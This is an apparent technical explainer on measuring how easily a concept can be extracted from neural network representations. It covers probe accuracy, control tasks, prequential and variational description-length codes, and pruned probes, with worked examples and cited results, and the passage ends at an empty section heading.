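# Description length and usable information as measures of how easily a concept is extracted from representations

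## Why probe accuracy does not show how easily a concept is extracted

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal activations carry. When a language model processes a sentence, each layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every word, called the word's representation at that layer. To test whether the representations contain a concept, such as grammatical number or the sentiment of a review, a researcher collects labeled inputs, records their representations, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from them. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the network's. The result is usually one number, the probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on.

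Part-of-speech tagging is the standard example. The Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated news text, gives each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe, the simplest common kind, on the first contextual layer of the language model ELMo. The probe correctly tagged 97.2 per cent of held-out words. The procedure has changed little since. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes the current protocol as training a linear classifier at each layer and declaring that a property is encoded wherever accuracy is high.

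High probe accuracy shows that the information is present and that a classifier of that kind can extract it after that much training, but not how difficult the extraction was. Two representations can both support 97 per cent accuracy even if one probe needed a few hundred labelled words to reach it and the other needed most of a million. Measures based on description length and usable information try to quantify that difference.

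### Bits, entropy and the learning curve

Most of these measures are in bits and are based on the probe's loss, which is more fine-grained than its accuracy. A probe outputs a probability for every possible tag. Its cross-entropy loss on one word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct tag. The loss is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99, and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01.

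The unit is meant literally. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the representations x and the same probe, and only the sender has the labels y. As Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain, a standard code lets the sender transmit n labels in

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, give or take one bit for the whole sequence. That sum is the probe's total cross-entropy loss, so the average loss is the number of bits per label. Without a probe, the sender can fall back on uniform guessing over K tags, which costs log₂ K bits each: 5.49 bits for 45 tags, or about 5,490 bits for a thousand words.

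Accuracy records only whether the probe gave the correct tag the highest probability. With two possible tags, a probe that gives the correct one a probability of 0.51 and a probe that gives it 0.99 both count as correct, though encoding the tag takes 0.97 bits with the first and 0.014 bits with the second.

Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is the average number of bits per label that a sender needs when the receiver knows how common each label is but has no representations. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the drop in entropy when the receiver also has the representations. If the two labels are equally common and each representation narrows the odds to 90/10, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. No code can use, on average, more than I(X;Y) fewer bits per label than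 the entropy.

Mutual information measures how much information a representation contains about the labels, but it does not measure how hard that information is to extract. Reversibly scrambling the vectors leaves it unchanged, however hard the scrambling makes the labels to find. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation loses no information about its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A measure of ease therefore has to limit either what the probe can compute or how much data it gets.

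A learning curve shows how much data a probe needs by plotting its held-out loss against the number of labels in its training set. For instance, the loss might be 2 bits per label after training on 100 labels and 0.2 bits after 10,000. The accuracy reported in ordinary probing corresponds to a single point at the right-hand end of the curve, where the probe has trained on all the labels.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, measured the accuracy, rather than the loss, of part-of-speech probes trained on 1, 10 and 100 per cent of the labelled sentences. The figures here are for probes on the first layer of three LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. One had random weights, one was an autoencoder trained to reproduce its input sentence, and one was a language model that reads in both directions.

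| Network under the probe | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 74.5 | 90.5 | 93.7 |
| Autoencoder | 80.1 | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| Bidirectional language model | 94.8 | 96.0 | 96.7 |

With 1 per cent of the labels, the language model's probe nearly reaches its final accuracy, while the untrained network's probe is still almost 20 points below its own final accuracy.

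### Where accuracy fails

The last column of that table, taken alone, suggests that training the language model raised accuracy by only three percentage points. Zhang and Bowman attributed the untrained network's high accuracy to memorisation. Each vector in a random LSTM contains information about the identities of neighbouring words that a classifier can recover. With enough labels, the classifier can memorise which configurations of words go with which tags. They tested this by training classifiers to identify a nearby word from a single vector, and the classifiers did better with vectors from the untrained networks than with those from any trained network.

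The problem affects transformers as well as LSTMs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared probes on BERT, an early transformer language model, with probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies. Only probes on BERT's middle layers scored significantly higher than those on the random copies for part-of-speech tagging, and no layer's probes did for the sentiment of film reviews.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, call such results nonsensical, arguing that random representations encode no linguistic property by construction. That seems too strong. An untrained network's vectors still indicate which word it has read, and guessing each word's most frequent tag is 89.9 per cent accurate in Zhang and Bowman's data. The probe's high score correctly shows that tags are predictable from the vectors, but it does not measure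 what the network learned.

The probe can also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much this learning contributes to a score. Control tasks are defined by two properties, structure and randomness. Structure means that a word's label depends only on its type, meaning which word it is, and not on its context. Randomness means that each type's label is drawn independently at random. In the tagging version, "run" might draw the adverb tag and would then be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag, and it can do no better than chance on words absent from its training set.

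Probes predicted random tags well. One with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags and 92.8 per cent on random ones. When the task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, the same kind of probe scored slightly higher on the control version (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3 per cent).

When two probes have both reached their ceiling, accuracy does not show how fast each got there, and any remaining difference in accuracy may be noise. Voita and Titov trained the same probe on ELMo's two contextual layers with different random seeds. The first layer led by 97.48 to 97.31 with one seed, and the second led by 97.48 to 97.38 with another.

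Probe accuracy can also stay level through most of a stretch of training. Reblitz-Richardson probed OLMo-2, a one-billion-parameter model, at 37 checkpoints early in its training for the difference between morally loaded and neutral sentences. Mean accuracy reached about 95 per cent by step 4,000 and stayed there for the remaining roughly 33,000 steps that the study covered.

It is harder to say whether the representations were changing in ways that matter while accuracy stayed flat. Reblitz-Richardson tests this by adding noise to the representations and recording how much the probe tolerates before it fails. By this measure, the layers kept changing after accuracy levelled off, but much of the change disappeared after a correction for the growing size of the activations. A comparison within layers is more persuasive. Fine-tuning on three different corpora gave peak probe accuracies of 0.74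 to 0.75, while the average noise the probes tolerated ranged from 5.6 to 7.4. Tolerating noise is different from needing few labels, so this is evidence that equal accuracy can hide differences between representations, but only indirect evidence about ease of extraction.

### Remedies that depend on a setting

Researchers saw these problems early and first responded by limiting the probe's capacity. Memorising an arbitrary tag for every word takes more capacity than learning a general rule. Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their tagging probe from 1,000 units to 10. Accuracy on real tags barely changed, while accuracy on the control task fell from 92.8% to 80.6%.

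But 10 was the right number for only one task. For grammatical dependencies, the hand-picked settings were a penalty on large weights for one probe and a 50-unit hidden layer for another. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably help.

Immer and colleagues argue that using only linear probes to avoid choosing a probe confuses linear with easy. Two classes can occupy clearly separate regions with a curved boundary between them, in which case a small neural probe will learn the concept quickly and a linear one never will. They also found tasks on which even a linear probe was too complex and overfitted. The best probe varied with both the task and the representation, so any fixed choice is liable to favour some representations over others.

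Another way to handicap the probe is to train it on fewer labels. In the table above, the language model's lead over the untrained network is 3 points with all the labels, 5.5 with a tenth of them and 20 with a hundredth, and the method gives no reason to treat any one of these as the true gap. The ranking can also change. The autoencoder beats the untrained network by more than 5 points with 1 per cent of the labels but loses to it with 10 per cent and with all of them. A reduction that suits one task may not suit another either. Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the training set worked well for tagging but badly damaged accuracy on dependencies.

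Their own proposal was to keep the control task as a permanent companion to the real one and report the difference, which they named selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The linear tagging probe has a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0, and the 1,000-unit probe 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5, although their accuracies on real tags are nearly equal. Selectivity therefore adds information that accuracy on real tags does not give, and it is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the same formula. But researchers still have to search through probe settings and decide how much accuracy to give up for how much selectivity. Voita and Titov add that this search does not separate representations with similar accuracy. With a probe tuned for selectivity, ELMo's two contextual layers still had accuracies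 of 97.3 and 97.0.

Using a control also requires designing one, and researchers disagree about whether the original design is good. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in a control task. In their view, combining structure with randomness makes the task fairly trivial, and a pure memoriser solves it best.

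*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity seems to be misleading. Its method uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier to get the label from the language model, and other tests in the paper suggested that this added little learning of its own. Yet the method scored 74.48 per cent on the tagging control, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared. The proposed explanation is that random labels do not guarantee that success on the control comes from the probe alone, which Hewitt and Liang had assumed.

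Outside tagging, assigning random labels by word type may be the wrong control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at that position. Both controls are sensible, but designing them required knowing about the shortcut in advance. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) makes a related proposal to interpret each score between a floor, set by what a declared set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, set by what the full input can predict. The floor then depends on which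 simple inputs the researcher declares.

Voita and Titov noticed that shrinking the probe and limiting the number of labels each set a hand-picked value for something that could be measured instead, either how complicated a probe the concept needs or how much data it needs. Description length measures this in bits and adds the bits needed to correct the probe's errors. Some later work has adopted it for the reasons above. For example, *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports description length because a probe may do well on random labels or on an untrained network.

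Whether description length and usable information are worth the added complexity depends first on whether they rank layers, models and tasks differently from accuracy. If the rankings are the same, these measures show larger differences but support few new conclusions. It also depends on whether they track salience, meaning how readily a model takes up one concept rather than a rival when trained further. A probe learns from frozen representations, but further training alters them, so a concept that is easy for a probe to extract may not be the one the model takes up.

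## Prequential codelength: scoring a probe by how fast it learns

Prequential codelength is the number of bits needed to send a set of labels to someone who already has the representations and trains a probe on the labels as they arrive. Each label takes nearly as many bits as it would without a probe until the probe has learned enough to predict the labels, so the faster the probe learns, the shorter the codelength. The measure adds up the probe's losses over a range of training-set sizes, so researchers don't have to decide how many labels to give the probe.

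### The minimum description length principle

The measure applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) summarises the principle as the view that the shortest description of a data set best explains it.

A description has to contain everything a reader needs to recover the data. If someone compresses labels with a trained probe, the reader needs that probe to decode them, so the total length has to include a description of the probe as well as the encoded labels. A large probe that predicts every label perfectly may therefore give a longer description than a small one that makes some mistakes.

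Rissanen's original method was the two-part code, in which the sender transmits a model's parameters and then the data encoded with that model. With neural networks, the parameters take far more bits than the encoded data. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, give the example of a network with a million parameters, which take 32 million bits at 32 bits each. That is about 200 times the number of bits needed to send the training labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, without a model.

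The prequential code never sends the parameters, so it needs no bits to encode them. Grünwald and Roos credit it to two 1984 publications, one by Rissanen and one by the statistician Philip Dawid. The word "prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential".

### How Alice sends Bob the labels

Accounts of the code usually call the sender Alice and the receiver Bob. As before, both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. Before Alice sends anything, they agree on the kind of probe, the training algorithm, the rule for stopping training and the random seed. They then proceed as follows:

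1. Alice sends the first block of labels by uniform guessing, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes, because Bob has no labels yet on which to train a probe.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. They use the same labels, algorithm and seed, so their probes are identical.
3. Alice encodes the second block with her probe, and Bob decodes it with his.
4. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far and use it for the next block. They repeat this until Bob has every label.

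Voita and Titov give a formula for the total, which in slightly simplified notation is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁), summed from i = 1 to S − 1

Here S is the number of blocks and t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. yᵢ₊₁ is all the labels in block i + 1, and xᵢ₊₁ is their representations. The probability pᵢ comes from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

In practice, researchers compute the codelength without transmitting anything. They train the probe on successively larger portions of the data, record its total loss on the next block each time, and add up these losses.

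Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1 per cent of the data and then roughly double the endpoint each time, until the eleventh block ends at 100 per cent. The Penn Treebank has roughly 950,000 training words, so the first block has about 950 words, whose labels take about 5,200 bits to encode, and the last block has half the corpus. This schedule requires ten probes, but the early ones need so little data that all ten together train on about as many labels as one ordinary probe.

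Memorising labels does not by itself shorten the code, because each probe encodes only labels it has not trained on. A network can reach 100 per cent accuracy on random labels in its training set, but Blier and Ollivier prove that no code can be expected to compress such labels by more than a few bits. For 1,000 fair coin flips, the chance that any given method saves more than 11 bits is at most about one in a thousand. The random labels in control tasks do compress, however, because a probe that has memorised a word's label can use it when the word recurs.

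### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, split evenly between two classes, in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on two representations, A and B, and gets these losses:

| Labels in the block | Probe's training labels | A: bits per label | A: bits for the block | B: bits per label | B: bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
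| 101–200 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.70 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.20 | 120 | 0.20 | 120 |
| Total | | | 330 | | 455 |

A and B have the same final loss, but A's codelength is 125 bits shorter. The entire difference comes from labels 101 to 400, where A's probe had already learned most of the task and B's had not.

Compression expresses the same result as a ratio. Uniform guessing would take 1,000 bits, so the compression is 1,000 / 330 = 3.03 for A and 1,000 / 455 = 2.20 for B. Blier and Ollivier's "compression ratio" is the inverse of this, so lower is better in their tables.

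Compression can be misleading when one class is much more common than the other. With a 90/10 split, the entropy is 0.47 bits per label, so a code that uses only the class frequencies has a compression of about 2.1. A probe could approach that figure even if the representations contained no information about the labels. This makes compressions hard to compare across tasks, though it does not affect a comparison of two representations on the same task.

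### The area under the learning curve

Each row of the table can be drawn as a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in the block and whose height is the loss of the probe that encodes them. Each height is also a point on the learning curve, so the total area of the rectangles, which is the codelength, approximates the area under the curve when the horizontal axis is linear rather than logarithmic. Dividing the codelength by the total number of labels gives the average height of the curve, which is 0.33 bits for A and 0.455 bits for B.

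The approximation is usually too high. The codelength for label 1,000 comes from a probe trained on 400 labels, although a probe trained on 999 would probably predict it better. Using blocks of one label each would remove this error, but the researcher would then have to train 999 probes.

Wider blocks can also change the gap between two representations' codelengths. If the first block in the example ended at 200 instead of 100, A's codelength would rise from 330 to 380 bits and B's from 455 to 460, so the gap would shrink from 125 bits to 80. A's codelength rises more because its probe had already learned something useful from the first 100 labels. Two codelengths are therefore comparable only if they come from the same schedule.

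In *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) report a real case in which final performance hides the difference. They overlaid three handwritten digits in each image, one red, one green and one blue, and labeled each image with its red digit. Some networks received only the red channel, some red and green, and some all three. After the networks had trained on 100,000 examples, their held-out performance did not clearly show which input was best.

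Bornschein and colleagues found that the red-only network's code was about 300 nats shorter than the others (about 430 bits, at 1.44 bits per nat). Most of that gap arose in the first 2,000 or so examples. Extra channels give the network more to rule out while it has few examples, even though they don't remove any information about the red digit.

### Data cost and model cost

Alice never sends the probe, but the codelength includes the extra bits she sends because Bob has to learn it from the labels. To estimate the number of extra bits, Voita and Titov take the probe trained on all the labels and calculate how many bits those labels would take if Bob already had that probe. This number is the data cost, and the rest of the codelength is the implied model cost.

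In the example, suppose the probe trained on all 1,000 labels has an average loss of 0.20 bits on those labels for both representations. The data part of the codelength is then 200 bits for both, which leaves a model part of 130 bits for A and 255 for B. By this measure, learning to extract the concept takes nearly twice as many bits from B as from A.

The split between data codelength and model codelength is less dependable than the total. It uses the final probe's loss on labels it has already trained on, and a large probe can push that loss towards zero by memorising them. If A's final probe reached 0.02 bits per label by memorising, the data codelength would fall to 20 bits and the model codelength would rise to 310, even though the probe had learned no faster or slower.

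### From image classifiers to language models

Blier and Ollivier brought the prequential code into deep learning by comparing it with other ways of encoding the labels of two image datasets, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The table gives codelengths in thousands of bits (kbits). The figures for the two-part codes include only the network's weights, so the true totals are higher.

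| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, after shrinking the network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22–24 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The best prequential codes compress the data by factors of about 49 on MNIST and 3.7 on CIFAR-10. The variational code, which sends the weights with limited precision, did much worse, even though variational training directly minimises its codelength. Blier and Ollivier could not fully explain the gap. In classical statistics, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes become equivalent as the dataset grows, provided the model is well-behaved and could have produced the data, but deep networks do not usually meet any of those conditions.

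The comparison made it plausible that large networks learn compact rules despite their many parameters. It also gave researchers an easy way to measure this, since the prequential code needs only ordinary training runs.

In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama and colleagues (2019) applied the prequential code to language models because they wanted to reward models that learn a new task from few examples. They considered a model that reaches 90 per cent accuracy after a hundred examples and stays there arguably better than one that needs a million examples to reach 90 per cent and then levels off at 92. They fine-tuned whole networks instead of training probes on frozen representations, so their codelengths measure how readily the whole network adapts.

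One of their tasks was SQuAD, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They compared the original BERT with a version that had first been trained on related tasks, including other question-answering datasets. The extra training raised the final F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, only from 86.5 to 87.1, but it cut the codelength from 102.4 to 31.7 kbits.

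Some of that difference depends on how Yogatama and colleagues coded the first block of 10,000 examples. The original BERT had no trained output layer for the task, so they coded the block by uniform guessing for that model. The other version could already answer questions, with an F1 of 62.9 before it saw any SQuAD examples, so they used its predictions from the start. They name this as a major reason for the gap. The result shows that the second model needed less new data, but a smaller first block would probably have reduced the difference.

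In an earlier comparison, BERT had a shorter code and a higher final score than ELMo on both SQuAD and a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so the two measures gave the same ranking. Voita and Titov then applied the code to probes on frozen representations, which is how most of the probing literature uses it.

### Settings that affect the codelength

The order of the labels matters because the early blocks are small. The first 950 words of the Penn Treebank are only about 40 sentences, and an unusual set of sentences would be poor early training data for the probe. Bornschein and colleagues shuffle each dataset once and keep the order fixed. Repeating the calculation with several random orders would show how much the result depends on the order, and this check matters most for small datasets. In the worked example, the first block contains a tenth of all the labels, compared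 with a thousandth in Voita and Titov's schedule.

Alice may try several random seeds and training settings and use the one that gives the shortest code, provided she tells Bob which she chose. Telling him which of 250 settings she chose adds only about 8 bits. In a comparison of representations, though, each one should get the same number of attempts, or the one with the longer search will have an advantage.

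Yogatama and colleagues were stricter and never tuned a model on the labels it was about to encode. They used default settings for the first trained model, and for each later block they used the settings that had worked best on the previous block.

Voita and Titov's standard probes stop training according to their loss on a separate development set of about 40,000 labelled words, and the online code reuses that training setup. Strictly, Bob would need those labels too, but the codelength doesn't include the bits needed to send them. This omission could matter most for the first probe, which trains on only about 950 words. It probably has little effect on comparisons between representations, because the same development labels are used for each, but it makes the codelengths too low as literal message lengths.

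Overconfidence has a larger effect. Suppose a two-class probe is right three times out of four and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99. Each label it gets wrong takes 6.6 bits to encode, so the average is 1.67 bits per label, which is worse than the 1 bit needed with uniform guessing. If the probe gave its choices a probability of 0.75 instead, the average would fall to 0.81 bits with no change in accuracy.

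The same problem can arise without neural networks. Grünwald and Roos advise against using raw observed frequencies to predict discrete data. After three heads in a row, the frequency of tails is zero, so encoding tails next would take infinitely many bits. They suggest adding half a count to each side, which gives tails a probability of 0.125, so encoding it takes 3 bits.

The usual remedy for neural networks is temperature calibration. The researcher sets aside a tenth of the labels sent so far, trains the network on the rest, and uses the reserved labels to choose one number that makes all the network's predictions more or less confident. *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021) adopts this method because large networks may overfit severely on few examples, and describes it as surprisingly effective. No equivalent was known for continuous outputs, so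 the paper first sorts continuous values into categories. A researcher probing for a continuous quantity could do the same.

Without such precautions, overfitting on the small early blocks can push the total codelength above that of uniform guessing. In one of Blier and Ollivier's tests on CIFAR-10, a large convolutional network did better than uniform guessing on new images after about 1,000 examples, but its high earlier losses kept its total codelength above the uniform one until about 5,000. This is known as the catch-up phenomenon. If a probing dataset ended before the probe caught up, the compression would be below 1 even though the probe could by then extract the concept.

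### Switching models and updating them continually

One solution to the catch-up phenomenon is to let Alice change models between blocks. Since she knows the labels, she can pick whichever model encodes the next block in the fewest bits and tell Bob which one it is. If one of the models guesses uniformly over the labels, a badly overfitted probe can't make a block's code much longer than it would be without a probe. Telling Bob which of two models to use adds at most one bit per block.

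Blier and Ollivier tried switching between uniform guessing, a small network and two versions of a large one. This reduced the codelength on CIFAR-10 from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits but made almost no difference on MNIST. They got nearly the same result on CIFAR-10, 34.9 kbits, by switching between copies of one network that had trained for different lengths of time. That method is easier to apply to a probe, because the researcher only has to save the probe at several points during training.

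Later work has looked for alternatives to training a new network for every block. Starting each network from the previous one's weights saves computation, but the resulting networks often generalise less well than networks trained on the same data from scratch. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) connected prequential coding with continual learning, the study of how to keep training a network as new data arrive.

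Bornschein and colleagues used that connection to estimate codelength with a single network that keeps learning. For each small batch of new examples, their method scores the network's predictions, adjusts the calibration by one step using the batch, and then trains the network on it. Between batches, the network trains again on old examples so that it does not forget them. The method reads these examples from several positions in the stored sequence, occasionally resetting one position to the beginning, to avoid holding the whole dataset in memory.

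For most computing budgets, continual training gave shorter codes than retraining from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the codelength was about 30 per cent below Blier and Ollivier's result without switching, but only about 8 per cent below their result with switching. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it was a third below an earlier result for the same kind of network. Retraining was better for very large budgets on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the continually trained network had lost some of its ability to generalise.

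These improvements show how much a codelength depends on the training method. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, Bornschein and colleagues kept the basic architecture but added softened training labels, rescaled weights and forward calibration (the one-step adjustment described above). The codelength for the same images and labels fell by 28 per cent, from 32,400 to 23,300 nats. A measured codelength is therefore an upper limit on the length needed to send the labels, and a better training method may lower it. A comparison between two representations means little unless both use the same training method.

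For probing frozen representations, the older method of retraining from scratch on each block still seems the sensible default. Probes are small, the usual schedule takes little more computation than one ordinary training run, and retraining from scratch avoids any harm from earlier training. Continual updating is more useful when the researcher has to train an entire large network.

### Recent uses

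Researchers now also use prequential codelength outside linguistic probing. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) studied methods that highlight the words in a prompt that most affected a model's answer. They tested whether the highlights reveal the source of the answer, which is either the supplied text or the model's memory. Their probe predicts the source from the highest importance scores in the text, usually the top five. They report the probe's average prequential codelength in bits per instance, where a lower value means a more informative explanation.

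Sun and colleagues included codelength because they considered their other measure, a form of mutual information, prone to overfitting. The two measures showed similar trends, so codelength served mainly as a check. With only five numbers as input, the measures may also have been less likely to differ than they would be with a thousand-dimensional representation.

A use closer to the question of salience comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They use prequential coding to estimate how many bits it takes to describe a rule that a network might learn, and then predict which rule the network will choose. For N training examples, they give each rule a total cost of

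description length of the rule + N × excess bits per label

where the excess is what the rule wastes compared with the best possible predictions. For instance, a crude shortcut might take 100 bits to describe and waste 0.3 bits per label, while a more accurate rule takes 400 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut has the lower total cost up to 1,500 examples, and the accurate rule has the lower cost after that. The predicted choice therefore depends on the size of the dataset as well as on how simple each rule is.

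Marty and colleagues tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits, which networks had to sort into those smaller and greater than 5. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue, while the digit's shape was harder to learn but more reliable. Every image also contained a small watermark that could be highly predictive, but a network would have to memorise the watermarks pattern by pattern. The theory predicts that a network will rely on colour when data are scarce and on shape once it has enough examples to justify the more complex rule. It should use the watermarks only when there are enough data to make memorising them worthwhile.

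They report that the networks switched from one feature to another in the order that the codelengths predicted. This is encouraging evidence that codelength can help predict which feature a network will use. But the features were largely artificial, the researchers controlled how complex and predictive each one was, and the networks learned from images rather than from a language model's existing representations.

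## Charging for the probe's complexity directly: variational codes, complexity curves and Bayesian evidence

The prequential code accounts for the probe's complexity indirectly, through the extra label bits Alice sends while Bob's copy is still learning. Alice can also account for it directly by sending Bob a description of the trained probe. A concept that is hard to extract should then need a probe that takes many bits to describe. Variational codes measure the length of that description. Pareto probing keeps the probe's complexity and accuracy separate and plots one against the other. Bayesian evidence penalises complexity by averaging over all the weights a probe could have.

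### The cost of sending weights

In a two-part code, Alice sends the probe's weights θ and then the labels, encoded with that probe:

L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

She and Bob first have to agree on a code for the weights. They can do so by choosing a prior α, which is a probability distribution over possible weights, and a precision ε, which is the step size to which Alice rounds each weight. A probe with m weights then takes

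L(θ) = −log₂(α(θ) εᵐ)

bits. Weights that are probable under the prior take fewer bits, and halving ε adds one bit per weight.

Voita and Titov's standard tagging probe has roughly two million weights, which take 66 million bits to send at 32 bits each. Sending all the labels while treating every tag as equally likely takes only 5.2 million bits.

Most of those 66 million bits are unnecessary, because a finite set of labels determines each weight only to within a range, and rounding the weight within that range barely changes the loss. For well-behaved statistical models, Grünwald and Roos give a code length of about (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant for k parameters learned from n labels, or about 10 bits per parameter with 950,000 labels. Neural networks do not generally meet the conditions for this result, and even 10 bits for each of two million weights would total 20 million. A usable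 code has to vary its precision, sending important weights only as precisely as the labels determine them and using almost no bits for unimportant ones.

### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

The variational code gives each weight its own precision by replacing the weight with a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with its own mean and width. If β is the joint distribution over all the weights, the codelength is

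L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)], with θ drawn from β

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂ β(θ)/α(θ). It is zero when β equals the prior α and grows as β narrows or moves away from α. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the probe's weights are drawn at random from β. Training minimises the sum, so a weight gets a narrow distribution only if this removes more bits from the second term than it adds to the first.

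Suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training gives the weight a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, encoding it takes 2.8 bits. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.001 raises that to 9.4 bits. A weight that the probe does not use can keep the prior as its distribution and take no bits.

The bits-back argument, which Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied to neural networks in 1993, explains why sending randomly drawn weights counts for fewer bits than their full description. Alice needs many bits to send the exact weights she drew, but she can use the bits of another message, which she has to send anyway, to determine the draw. Once Bob has decoded the labels, he can run the same training, find β, and work out which bits produced that draw. He has then received part of the second message without Alice sending it separately,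 and subtracting those bits from her total leaves the KL term.

Blier and Ollivier trained a network with this objective on MNIST's handwritten digits, once with the real labels and once with random ones. With the real labels, the weights accounted for about half the codelength. With the random labels, the total settled at the codelength of uniform guessing, and the weights contained no information about the labels.

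The penalty can also be too severe. In the same work, the networks with the shortest variational codes were small, and the best one for CIFAR-10 classified fewer than 70 per cent of new images correctly, while the network with the best prequential code reached 93.3 per cent. But Voita and Titov's variational probes had accuracies close to those of ordinary probes.

### What pruning shows about a probe

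Voita and Titov's variational probes use a type of layer that Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017) designed in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* to make networks smaller and faster. In these layers, all the weights leading out of a unit share a scale, and the prior favours scales near zero. If a unit contributes little to predicting the labels, the noise in its scale grows large relative to the mean. The researcher can then delete the unit and its outgoing weights.

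The units that remain show how large a probe the task needed. For ELMo, the table lists the number of inputs kept, followed by the number of units kept in each hidden layer. Every probe started at 1024-1000-1000. The weight counts are calculated from the unit counts and exclude bias terms.

| ELMo layer | Labels | Accuracy | Units kept | Weights kept | Codelength (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
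| 0 | Real tags | 93.5 | 406-33-49 | 17,000 | 163 |
| 0 | Control | 96.3 | 427-214-137 | 127,000 | 267 |
| 1 | Real tags | 97.7 | 664-55-35 | 40,000 | 85 |
| 1 | Control | 92.2 | 824-272-260 | 307,000 | 470 |
| 2 | Real tags | 97.3 | 750-75-41 | 61,000 | 103 |
| 2 | Control | 88.7 | 815-308-481 | 421,000 | 612 |

Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence. This is enough for the control task, where the tag depends only on the word, but not always for real tags, so accuracy is higher on the control task. But after pruning, the control probe kept about seven times as many weights as the probe for real tags, most of them presumably for memorising individual words.

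The size of the pruned probe does not by itself measure how easily a concept can be extracted. For real tags, the probe on layer 1 kept more than twice as many weights as the probe on layer 0, but its total codelength was about half that of the layer 0 probe because it predicted the labels much better.

The size of the pruned probe also differed little between trained and random representations. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy whose contextual layers had random weights, starting from probes with 256 units in each of two hidden layers. For recognising named entities from layer 1, the trained network's probe kept 16 and 35 units in those layers, and the random network's kept 18 and 36. The codelengths differed more, at 27 kbits for the trained network and 34 kbits for the random one.

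Codelength for real tags barely changed with the size of the starting probe. Across ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units, it stayed between 82 and 85 kbits at layer 1. For the control task it ranged from 468 to 648 kbits, still far above the range for real tags. This supports Voita and Titov's claim that researchers need not search for the right probe size, but the comparison did not test different priors.

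### Accuracy against complexity as a curve

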